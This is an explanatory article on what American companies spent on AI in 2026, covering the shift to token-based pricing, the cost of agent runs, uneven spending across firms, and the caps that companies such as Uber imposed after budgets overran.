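# AI spending in corporate America: costs, pushback and what companies get back

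## What companies pay for when they buy AI

Corporate AI spending is what companies pay for software that runs on large language models, which are programs that produce text and code in response to written requests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and many smaller vendors have sold such software to businesses since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. For about three years, companies bought most of it like other office software, with a subscription for each employee who needed one. In late 2025 and 2026, vendors moved many business customers to pricing based on usage, just as employees were starting to give the software long jobs that use far more computing than a chat. Bills grew faster than companies had planned, and some companies capped use, moved to cheaper models or cancelled tools. Such steps are called pushback when cost or weak results prompt them.

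The return on AI is the value it adds to a company minus its full cost, divided by that cost. The full cost includes more than the vendor's bill. The break-even gain is the rise in a worker's output at which AI pays for itself. Economists measure such gains across a whole company in two ways. Labour productivity is output or sales per worker or per hour. It rises when people work better, but also when the same people simply get more expensive equipment. Total factor productivity is the output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain, so it leaves out the effect of the extra equipment. If a firm installs costly computers and then sells 5% more with the same staff, its labour productivity has risen by 5%, but its total factor productivity may hardly have changed. Part of total factor productivity is organisation capital, the lasting knowledge of how to produce that a company builds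 up through experience.

### What is on sale

The simplest purchase is a seat, a fixed-price subscription for one user. According to OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business*, a Premium seat costs $100 a month on an annual contract, or $125 month by month, and its usage limit is five times that of a Standard seat.

With metered access, a company's own programs send text to a model over the internet through an interface called an API, and the vendor charges for the amount of text, with no flat fee. This is called usage-based pricing. Vendors measure text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Pricing* page puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000.

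An AI agent is a system that works through a task in many steps, calling tools and rereading its own record of the work. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, do this for software development. Vendors have sold agents both as part of per-seat subscriptions and by metered usage, and the switch from seats to metering accounts for much of the trouble in 2026.

A company can also build a model into a product it sells, and its AI bill then rises as customers use the product more. The best-known example is the code editor Cursor, which grew from $1 million to $2 billion in annual revenue in 26 months while relying on other companies' models, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026). The report draws on the card and bill payments that Ramp handles for more than 50,000 businesses.

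In all of these, cost depends heavily on the choice of model. A frontier model is one of the most capable and expensive on sale at a given time. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.10 for its small Haiku 5.5, on prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, an eightyfold difference. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, usually costs less than a frontier model. Because buyers mix models and negotiate discounts, the list price of the best model is a poor guide to their effective price, the average they pay per million tokens. A company that sent nine tenths of its input to Haiku 5.5 and the rest to Fable 5.2 would pay an effective input price of $0.89 per million.

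### How a metered bill adds up

Vendors count separately the tokens that go into a model (the request, plus any documents or earlier conversation that go with it) and the tokens that come out. Output costs more, five times as much on most current price lists. Input that the model has processed recently gets a discount, because the vendor can store the processed version and reuse it. This is caching. OpenAI gives the resulting formula in its rate card for large business customers:

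cost = input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The session takes in 50,000 tokens and produces 15,000, so the input costs $0.20 and the output $0.30. Running the session costs another $0.08, which brings the total to $0.58. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total falls to about $0.43.

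The bill also depends on how a company uses the models. Anthropic charges half price for work that can wait and double for a faster version of its main models. OpenAI notes that asking a model to reason harder doesn't change the price per token but can increase the number of tokens. Tools add tokens too. A definition of the controls for a web browser adds about 6,600 to every request that includes it.

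### Why agents cost so much more than chats

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at every step of a task, an agent's software has to send the model the whole record so far: the instructions, each file the agent has opened, and each command and its result. The input therefore grows as the task goes on.

Suppose each step adds k tokens to the record. The first step sends k tokens, the second 2k, and the nth sends nk. The total over n steps is

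k + 2k + … + nk = k·n(n+1)/2

If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record (k = 2,000), which is less than an average web page, ten steps use 110,000 input tokens and a hundred steps use 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. The same hundred steps would use 1.1 million if they were split into ten unrelated tasks of ten steps, each starting with an empty record.

Caching changes the price of these tokens but not their number. At each step, the software stores the k new tokens at slightly more than the normal input price and reads all the older ones at a steep discount. For Opus 5.5, storing costs $5 per million tokens and reading costs $0.20. Over a hundred steps, the software stores 200,000 tokens for $1.00 and reads 9.9 million for $1.98. The table compares this with two more expensive models, Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's most capable model, whose rates come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

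| Input cost at list price | 10 steps, no caching | 10 steps, cached | 100 steps, no caching | 100 steps, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.44 | $0.12 | $40.40 | $2.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.88 | $0.22 | $80.80 | $3.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.10 | $0.34 | $101.00 | $12.40 |

Companies also pay for output. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 new tokens at each step, output adds a dollar over a hundred steps on Opus 5.5. The long task then costs about $4 with caching and $41 without.

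The discount on reading cached tokens varies widely between vendors, which is why the cached run on Astra costs three times as much as the one on Fable, although their input prices are close. The discount also expires. Anthropic's cheapest cache setting lasts five minutes, so if a slow test or a coffee break delays the hundredth step for longer than that, the software must store all 200,000 tokens again, and the step costs $1.00 instead of five cents.

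In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems, using an agent that included its full history in the input for every round. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input made up most of the cost even with caching. The paper calls the growth of input exponential, though its description of the loop suggests growth closer to quadratic. Using more tokens did not reliably improve the work. Across repeated runs of the same problem, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

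### From seats to meters

Flat fees suited chatbots because one person can type only so many questions in a day, but agents' usage isn't limited by how much a person types. In August 2025 Anthropic added Claude Code to the premium seats in its business plans, with the option to pay for extra use. It promised at the time that seats would "include enough usage for a typical workday".

That arrangement lasted about three months for new large customers. It changed in November 2025, according to an Anthropic spokesperson cited in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*. Until then, the company's Enterprise plan had cost up to $200 per user per month and included a set amount of use. In February 2026 the price of the new plan became $20 per user. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* explains that this fee covers only access and that the company charges for every token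 at its standard list rates. Customers on old contracts move to the new plan when they renew, which is why many noticed the change only in April 2026. Fredrik Filipsson, a consultant who negotiates software licences, thought the new pricing could triple costs for some customers.

Other vendors followed within months. OpenAI switched Codex from charging per message to charging per token on April 2, 2026, and extended this to existing Enterprise customers on April 23. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's code-hosting site, moved its Copilot coding assistant to token-based credits on June 1. Business seats still cost $19 or $39 per user per month, but the fee now works as prepayment, so a $19 seat comes with $19 of credits. At the rates above, that would pay for just under five of the hundred-step Opus runs. The change has since reached general office software. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking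 program Jira, set December 3, 2026 as the date to start billing on most of its new meters for AI and automation, according to Nordqvist's *AI agents are changing how businesses pay for software* (2026). Microsoft planned to turn on usage billing by default from December 1 for new Copilot Business licences sold through partners, according to Frontier's *Microsoft Makes Metered AI Default-On for New CSP Copilot Business Sales* (2026).

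OpenAI still sells ChatGPT Business by the seat, with a usage allowance included, and a company buys credits only if it wants to let people go past their limits, according to *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*.

GitHub said it made the change because of cost. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the difference. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports that over 30 days on individual plans he used tokens worth $2,180 at list price and paid $200 in subscriptions. List prices presumably include a substantial profit, so the vendors may not have lost money on him. Willison thinks the pricing changed because vendors had found customers who would pay full price. Both explanations are probably right. Flat fees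 for heavy agent users were hard to sustain, and by early 2026 agents had become useful enough that vendors could stop offering flat fees.

### Why finance can forecast seats but not tokens

A company that buys 200 Copilot Enterprise seats at $39 each a month knows in advance that they will cost $93,600 a year. To budget for tokens, it has to guess how many tasks people will give to agents, how many tokens each task will take, and which models the agents will use.

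It is hard to predict how many tokens a task will use, even when the task has been fully described. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Human estimates of difficulty help only a little. Among problems that experts thought a programmer could fix in under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem they expected to take over an hour. Models also predicted their own token use poorly. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model guessed too low.

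*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting program trained on past runs that does better, though mostly after the work has begun. On coding tasks with the model GPT-5.4, its average error was 144,000 tokens before the start and 80,000 for forecasts of what remained once the run was under way. Before the start, it was on average slightly worse than the best existing method. How an employee words a request also affects token spending. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), spending rose by 29.7% when researchers cut full task specifications down to a plain description of the problem.

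But the same researchers found that the spread of costs, unlike the cost of one run, takes few resources to predict. Chance differences between runs largely cancel out in bulk, so they are unlikely to be a finance department's main difficulty. If token use on a single task varies by as much as its average, and runs are independent, the total for 10,000 tasks will typically land within about 1% of the expected total. Yet Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reported that AI costs at the biggest spenders jump by 50% or more in about one month in four. Randomness within runs can't produce swings that large. Some may come from the timing of payments, since companies often buy credits in blocks, but changes in what people do and in what vendors charge are likelier causes.

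Both changed quickly in early 2026. Employees at some technology companies took up tokenmaxxing, the practice of treating high token use as a sign of good work, and a few employers ranked employees by token use on internal leaderboards. Prices changed as new models came out. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, Willison noted. One employee can also now start many agents at once, so the number of employees, on which the old budgets were based, no longer limits the amount of work. *As AI enters a new phase, CFOs gather useful intelligence*, published in March 2026 by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, described the change to finance chiefs under the heading "The end of predictable IT bills."

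A company can make its AI bill predictable by setting spending limits. Anthropic lets customers set a limit for the whole organisation or for one person. When someone reaches a limit, work stops until the next billing period or until an administrator raises it. Anthropic's usage page for administrators counts the working days people lose this way. OpenAI's credit-based Enterprise plans have no cap by default on spending beyond the prepaid credits, so unless the company sets one, eligible use can continue at extra charge after the credits run out.

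## How much American companies spend on AI, and how unevenly

Few American companies spend enough on AI to need a spending limit. Among those that paid for AI in October 2026, the median company spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the median in the top 1% spent about $10,200. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, took both figures from the Ramp AI Index, a monthly record of Ramp customers' AI spending, for *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

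Ramp's software identifies AI payments from the merchant names and line items on the receipts and bills that customers upload. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product or service. The sample covered just over 30,000 businesses when Ramp (2025) launched the index, and grew to more than 70,000 by June 2026 and more than 85,000 by that autumn.

By this measure, 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in October 2026, up from about 44% in September 2025. The rate varies a lot by industry. In September 2026 it was 79.9% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and 33.0% in hotels and restaurants. The index doesn't count free tools, personal accounts that employees use for work, or AI features inside other software, so some of the customers it counts as not paying for AI do use it.

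Ramp also sells software for tracking and controlling token spending, so it benefits when companies worry about their AI bills. That probably affects which results it emphasizes more than it affects the payment records. Anyone can download Ramp's data, and in October the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis added 14 of its data series to the bank's public database, though this doesn't verify how Ramp collects them.

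### What companies pay per employee

The table compares October with the first figures of this kind, from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). That report came out on June 9, so its figures probably describe May.

| AI spend per employee per month | June report | October 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median paying company | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |
| Top 10% of payers (median of the group) | $611 | $801 | 31% |
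| Top 1% of payers (median of the group) | $7,449 | about $10,200 | 37% |

Ramp gives the median of each top group, so $801 is roughly what a company at the 95th percentile of payers spends, not the threshold for entering the top 10%. The table leaves out companies that pay nothing, which make up about 43% of Ramp's customers. If Ramp included them, the median company would sit near the 12th percentile of today's payers and would spend well under $16.

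The rises in the table are less certain than they look, because Ramp's figures for recent months change after publication. In August, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* put July spending in the top 1% at about $7,400 per employee. A month later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) raised it to $7,976 because more July transactions had arrived. By the time September's results were out, the July figure had reached $9,873, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), an article on a site for software businesses. The July estimate therefore grew by a third in about two months, nearly as much as the whole 37% rise in the table. New customers joining the sample may explain part of this. If May's figure has needed a similar correction, spending in the top 1% hardly rose between May and October.

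Revisions can also lower the figures. Ramp first published a September median of $15.70, but Kharazian reported that the median rose by $0.93 in October, which implies $15.39 for September. Revisions have affected the size of changes more than their direction. Ramp first reported that the top 1% cut spending by 9.7% in August, and its later figures show a cut of 13%. Ramp warns that the top 1% is a small and volatile group. In a sample of 85,000, it would contain fewer than 500 companies.

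A high figure doesn't mean that each employee uses a lot of AI, either. Ramp divides all of a company's AI payments by its headcount, and those payments include API tokens and rented AI computing, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Some companies buy these to run a product they sell. A startup with 20 employees, for example, might spend $300 a month on AI tools for each of them and $200,000 a month on tokens to serve its customers. It would spend $10,300 a month per employee, more than the typical company in the top 1%, but only about 3% of that would be for AI its staff use.

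In June, Ramp found that spending in the top 1% came to less than half of an engineer's typical monthly salary. That comparison makes sense only if the money is spent on tools for staff. Ramp can separate subscriptions and coding agents from tokens bought through an API, but those tokens may serve either staff or customers. For the heaviest spenders, $10,200 is therefore best read as the AI cost of running the business, divided by a headcount that is often small.

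### How much the heaviest spenders account for

Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and that most of this 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. SaaStr calculates that a 100-employee company with typical top-1% spending pays about $957,000 a month for AI, roughly as much as 600 median companies of the same size combined.

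By a rough calculation, if 100 paying companies were the same size, and one spent $10,200 per employee, nine spent $801 and ninety spent $16.32, the first would account for 54% of the total. To reach 80%, the biggest spenders would have to spend far more than the median for their group or have more employees than most companies, both of which are plausible.

But Ramp sees only its own customers' payments, so it can't measure what the two vendors earn from all businesses, although Fortune (2026) repeated the 80% as a share of their enterprise revenue. Outside figures for Anthropic are lower. The research firm YipitData estimates that Anthropic's top 1% of customers brought in 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier, according to 许's article *AI交易裂缝扩大* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Anthropic's filings for its planned stock market listing show that two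 customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, its five largest customers supplied about 25%, according to Sacra, which researches private companies, and in the third quarter those five supplied 21%.

These estimates cover different customers, so they needn't agree. The 80% figure is probably too high for the vendors' business customers as a whole, because Ramp attracts the kind of young, fast-growing company that spends most. The estimates all support the idea that a change of plan at a few hundred companies can affect the vendors' revenue more than thousands of new subscribers can.

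Among Ramp's payers, the median venture-backed company spends $76 per employee a month on AI and the median company owned by private equity spends $7, TechInformed reports. Part of the reason may be that startup investors usually want fast growth and accept losses to get it, while private equity owners tend to watch costs. Venture-backed companies are also more likely to build AI into what they sell.

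### Which employees use it, and which cost the most

Kharazian's November update was the first to split AI spending by department. Engineering accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could classify. Customer support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, and all other departments together made up less than 15%. Kharazian thinks the rise in support spending may come from chatbots that answer customers. It is too early to call this a general shift, because so few companies account for so much of the spending that a handful of large chatbot projects could produce a jump of that size.

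OpenAI's own records show a very different mix of AI users. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organisations. All five authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors. For the 1,764 organisations where messages could be linked to job titles, the paper examines use six months after each signed up. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of weekly users. Executives, founders and partners made up 9%, and finance and marketing about 5% each. Many users had no usable job title, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher. Writing was the most widespread use, with more than half of active users doing documentation or technical writing in a given week.

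Engineers can be a ninth of users and still account for most of the cost, because they are the main users of coding agents, and a long agent task can cost many times as much as a chat. The study also leaves out API use and other vendors' products, such as Claude Code, and ends in March 2026, when nearly all the text that ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated still came from ordinary ChatGPT. Anthropic's customers show the same split. According to SaaStr's reading of the company's filing, Enterprise plan users who didn't use Claude Code cost their employers under $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of Claude Code users cost roughly 20 times as much.

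About half of the growth in ChatGPT Enterprise use between June 2025 and March 2026 came from existing customers. The number of tokens the product generated rose about sevenfold in total and about fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025.

Among listed American companies, those that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had a median of 2,934 employees, against 424 for the others. Among the buyers, however, larger companies used it less per employee. Ramp found a similar pattern in spending. Among businesses that pay for AI, the median one with fewer than 25 employees spends $23 per employee each month, and the median one with 100 or more spends $3. This is partly because a small company spreads the price of each seat over fewer employees. One $100 seat comes to $20 per employee in a company of five, while a company of 500 would need 100 seats to reach that figure and 15 to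 reach $3.

### How much of the use is autonomous

Employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours, according to *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), a note written with Kharazian that compared token use on each day of the week with ordinary card spending. Software that ran nonstop would use about a seventh of its weekly tokens (14.3%) on a Sunday. The Sunday share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as for card transactions (6.5%). This is evidence against SaaStr's claim that most of the big vendors' revenue comes from a few hundred companies with agents running around the clock.

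Automated agents could account for at most 44% of all tokens, down from a maximum of 69% in late 2025. This limit assumes that people used no AI on Sundays, so that all of Sunday's 6.3% of tokens came from agents working evenly through the week (7 × 6.3% = 44%). People do some work on Sundays, so the real share must be lower, and it could be close to zero.

An agent that answers customer emails or checks new code without human help would also be busiest on weekdays, when the emails and code arrive, so the Sunday test can't distinguish it from an employee at a keyboard. The token data come from customers of Ramp's token-tracking product, a group that Ramp describes as unrepresentative of AI spending on its platform. These companies are probably heavier users than most and more concerned about cost, and some may already have shut down agents that ran all weekend for little benefit.

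### Why the Census Bureau finds far fewer users

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% said yes, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The figure for the whole second quarter was just over 21%, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper cited by TechInformed. Ramp's rate is more than two and a half times as high.

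When Ramp launched its index, it attributed the gap between its figure and the Census Bureau's to the Census question, which then asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. A company that used AI only for accounting might well have said no. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the question to cover any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). The gap stayed wide, so the old wording can't have been the main cause.

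Company size doesn't explain the gap between the Ramp and Census figures either. Most American businesses are smaller than Ramp's typical customer, and small ones use less AI, but the gap exists at every size. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* breaks down the Census results to August 9 by number of employees, and the rate ranges from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. Ramp's September figures are 50.0% for small businesses and 65.7% for large ones. Even hotels and restaurants, the slowest adopters among Ramp's customers, are well ahead of the Census average for all businesses.

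Ramp's figures and the Census survey's may also differ because of the kind of company that chooses Ramp and what counts as adoption. Ramp says that software startups make up less than 10% of its customers, but that its customers are growing faster than the average business and adopt technology sooner. Ramp also counts a whole company as an adopter for the month if one employee charges a $20 subscription to a company card, while the manager who answers the Census survey may not know about the subscription or may not think it counts. Free tools have the opposite effect, because the Census counts them and Ramp does not.

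Estimates also depend on whom researchers ask and how they weight the answers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights one round of the survey both by firm and by employment. When weighted by employment, a company with 1,000 workers counts 100 times as much as one with ten. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, adds a survey of workers, and Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, cite their earlier study of senior executives.

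| Measure | Period | Share using or paying for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, Census Bureau | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for work | Nov 2025 | about 41% |
| Firms, according to their senior executives | late 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp customers paying for AI | Oct 2026 | 56.8% |

The Census rate of about one in five is the best guide for American businesses in general. More than half of Ramp's customers pay for AI, but the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed, wrongly applied that figure to all businesses when it introduced the Ramp series.

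### What executives expect to spend

In March 2026, Barrero and colleagues, several of whom work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, asked executives what their firms had spent on AI in 2025 and would spend in 2026. Firms reported spending an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, about 50% more. These averages are weighted by employment, so they describe spending on the average worker and mostly reflect large firms. More than half of the firms expected to spend $200 or less per employee in 2026, while the top 10% planned to spend at least $2,800.

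The median firm's $200 or less a year looks close to Ramp's October median, which comes to $196 over twelve months, but the match is partly luck because the two figures measure different things. Ramp counts only payments to AI vendors and only the firms that make them. The Atlanta question covered all firms, including those that spend nothing, and executives were told to count hardware, training and IT support as well as software.

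Those extra costs may also explain a disagreement over company size. The Atlanta study found the largest investments among larger firms, whereas Ramp and the ChatGPT study found that larger firms spend or use less per employee. A big company is more likely to buy its own hardware and pay staff to run AI systems, neither of which appears in a vendor's bill or a count of messages. Spending also differs by industry, with firms in professional and business services expecting to spend $3,470 per employee in 2026 and manufacturers nearly $900.

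The 2026 figures are plans that executives made before OpenAI and GitHub moved their business customers to usage-based pricing in the spring. Executives also had to estimate items that few companies record separately, such as the share of IT support that goes to AI.

Multiplying the $2,068 average by the number of private-sector employees gives about $280 billion for 2026. Barrero and colleagues note that this is close to a $285 billion estimate from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. But that estimate, published in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), measures what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025, not what companies spend on using AI, so the match is a coincidence and can't confirm the total.

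A few answers also have a large effect on the total. To keep extreme values from distorting the average, the researchers lowered the highest 1% of responses to the 99th percentile. Without that adjustment, the average for 2026 would be $3,108 per employee, and the same multiplication would give about $420 billion.

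## Why AI budgets overran in 2026 and what companies did about it

In March 2026, when executives told the Atlanta researchers that they expected to spend about 50% more on AI that year, spending at some large companies was already growing much faster. Jue Wang of the consulting firm Bain & Company said that token costs at the big businesses it advises had been doubling almost every other month, according to ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), an Associated Press story from July. Wang gave the example of a company with 20,000 developers who each use $200 of tokens a month, which adds up to a monthly bill of $4 million that no manager had planned for. Orosz (2026), who writes a newsletter for software engineers, estimated that business users' spending had risen about tenfold within a few months.

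Growth like that uses up an annual budget early. If monthly spending starts the year at r and doubles every d months, the total after t months is

(r × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1)

Setting this equal to the budget and solving for t gives the month when the money runs out.

| Monthly spending doubles every | Budget covers 12 months at January's rate | Budget is 50% higher | Budget is twice as high |
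|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | gone after 4.7 months | 5.7 months | 6.4 months |
| 3 months | 5.7 months | 7.1 months | 8.1 months |
| 6 months | 7.5 months | 9.7 months | 11.5 months |

At the pace Wang described, even a finance department that had budgeted for twice January's spending would have run out in July.

### How spending got ahead of the budget

Costs jumped after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. These models came with much better tools for developers, who used them more, according to InternetUA's *Мільйони доларів за токени* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a TechCrunch article. Work was also moving from chats to agents. Cockroach Labs reports that the research firm Gartner estimates an agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a standard chatbot. Bai and colleagues measured a far higher figure, 1,200 times,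 for coding, probably because Gartner's estimate also covers simpler tasks. Even a fivefold increase would far exceed a budget based on chatbot use.

Some employers also rewarded high use. Uber ranked its teams by total use of AI tools, and Amazon ranked employees by tokens used. Meta employees competed on Claudeonomics, a leaderboard of the company's top 250 token users, according to The State of AI, a newsletter relaying a story from the technology news site The Information. Meta had told its staff in November 2025 that showing results from AI would be a core expectation for 2026. It also considered AI use in performance reviews, according to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026).

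AI suppliers encouraged the trend. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was excited to see what tokenmaxxing startups would do.

Tokens are easy to count, but a high count can come from wasteful habits. An employee who does ten short tasks in one long session can use about nine times as many input tokens as a colleague who starts a new session for each task, and would rank far higher on a leaderboard for the same work. People also pad their numbers when status depends on them, and The State of AI reports that some people at Meta did this.

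Finance departments could see little of this as it happened. Token costs were hidden while most employees had flat-rate subscriptions or price-capped pilot projects, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Even afterwards, a company can struggle to work out who spent what. J.R. Storment runs the FinOps Foundation, a group for people who manage companies' cloud computing costs. He told TechCrunch that tracking token costs means handling trillions of rows of data a month, compared with hundreds of millions for cloud costs.

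### Uber's budget and its cap

Uber's overrun is the best documented because its executives described it on the record. By March 2026 the company's AI-related costs had risen sixfold since 2024, according to Port's *Inside the Software Factory*. In April the chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year.

Later articles disagree about which budget this was. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Mills, 2026) calls it the IT budget, *Uber’s tech chief says the AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ era is ending* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it the budget for Claude Code, and *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) calls it the budget for AI coding tools. One of the two narrower versions is probably right, since Uber could hardly have spent its whole IT budget for the year by April and carried on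 as before.

Uber confirmed a cap in June. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that each employee can spend up to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, and that spending on one tool doesn't count towards the limit on another, according to *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (Lung, 2026). An engineer who uses both Claude Code and Cursor can therefore spend up to $3,000 a month. Landymore describes the cap as $1,500 a month per employee, leaving out that it applies to each tool separately. The cap covers only agentic coding software. Employees can track their spending on a dashboard and ask for permission to exceed the limit.

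The limit is probably loose for most engineers and mainly restrains a few extreme users. Uber's API cost per engineer was $500 to $2,000 a month, according to CloudEagle's *Uber Burned Through Its 2026 AI Budget in Four Months* (2026). CloudEagle sells software for managing subscriptions and benefits from alarm about AI bills. But if its range is right, even an engineer at the top of it could stay under the limit by splitting the work between two tools.

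Uber published its results on August 27 in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, a blog post by one of its engineers (Medisetty, 2026). Weekly requests from agents had grown 9.4 times since February, but total AI spending had been stable since April, according to Mills's account of the post. For the same model, the cost per 1,000 requests was nearly 34% below its April peak. The cost per session was 52% below its June high.

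A 34% fall in the cost of a request pays for only about 50% more requests at the same total spending, so something else must have changed as well. Either most of the growth in requests came before April, or Uber moved a good deal of work to cheaper models. Both are likely, and Neppalli Naga lists trials of open-weight models among the reasons for the lower bills.

He also wrote that costs had fallen "not because we've restricted access", and that Uber had treated efficiency as an engineering problem, Fortune (2026) reports. That is hard to reconcile with a cap unless few engineers reach it. Uber introduced the cap in roughly the same months as the engineering changes, so its figures can't show which reduced costs more. They also don't measure what the extra requests achieved. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said in May that he couldn't yet link heavier AI use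 to more useful features for customers.

### What other companies did

The evidence about other companies is thinner. It is strongest for Meta, where a spokesperson told The Information that controlling AI costs was a known priority. Two unnamed people said Meta had asked engineers in a new division to improve its own coding tool, MetaCode, so that staff would rely less on Claude, according to a passage quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter. Meta still has to pay for the computers that run MetaCode, so some of the cost remains. Landymore reports that Meta has dropped its leaderboard too.

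Amazon also scrapped its leaderboard. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) distinguishes this from the caps at other companies. The move is better read as a change in what Amazon rewards than as a limit on staff spending.

Constantin also cites a report in The Information that AT&T had begun to limit some employees' access to GitHub Copilot. That report appeared on June 17, about two weeks after GitHub started charging for Copilot by the token. The new pricing is a likely reason, judging only by the timing.

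Walmart replaced unlimited tokens with an allowance on a tool that employees use to make spreadsheets and presentations, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. If that's right, the budget problem had spread beyond software developers by June.

In May, Microsoft began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences and moving its engineers to a version of GitHub Copilot, according to a report in The Verge that Angelo cites. Microsoft owns GitHub, so it had reasons to prefer Copilot besides the price.

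Reports about Apple are weaker. In April, Wccftech's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI* (2026) repeated an anecdote that some purchasing teams had a daily budget of up to $300 for Claude and that managers were singling out low users. PYMNTS (2026), a payments news site, reported in a November 5 headline that Apple had capped its AI spending. If both reports are true, Apple went from criticizing low use to capping spending in under seven months.

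The most dramatic story is unconfirmed and has no named source. An unnamed company supposedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month after giving it to employees without setting any limits. Wallstreetcn attributes the story to Bloomberg and InternetUA attributes it to TechCrunch, while Landymore calls it a report. These versions may all go back to one anonymous account, in which case the repetition adds no evidence. The sum is also hard to believe as ordinary employee use, since it works out to $5,000 per employee at a company of 100,000 people and $50,000 at a company of 10,000. A runaway automated process could perhaps explain it, but so could a mistake in the retelling.

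The New York Times reported in March that an employee at one business spent more than $150,000 a month on tokens. Landymore also cites this figure, which is easier to believe because $150,000 a month would buy about 120 uncached hundred-step runs a day at Opus 5.5's current prices, and one person directing many agents could start that many.

### What each control saves and what it risks

Medisetty divides Uber's AI bill into six factors, which Port sets out:

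total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A turn is one exchange between the engineer and the agent, and a request is one call from the agent to the model. Uber wants the first two factors to grow, because they measure how widely employees use the tools, so it looks for savings in the other four. Small cuts compound because the factors multiply. If a company trims turns, requests and tokens by 10% each, its bill falls by 27%.

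Caps limit how much employees spend and leave them to decide how to stay under the limit. They are good at preventing extremely large bills. Under Uber's rule, the employee with the $150,000 bill would have had to stop at $1,500 a month on each tool. But caps do little to reduce average spending, and a separate limit for each tool encourages employees to switch tools when they reach it. Someone with four approved coding tools could spend $6,000 a month.

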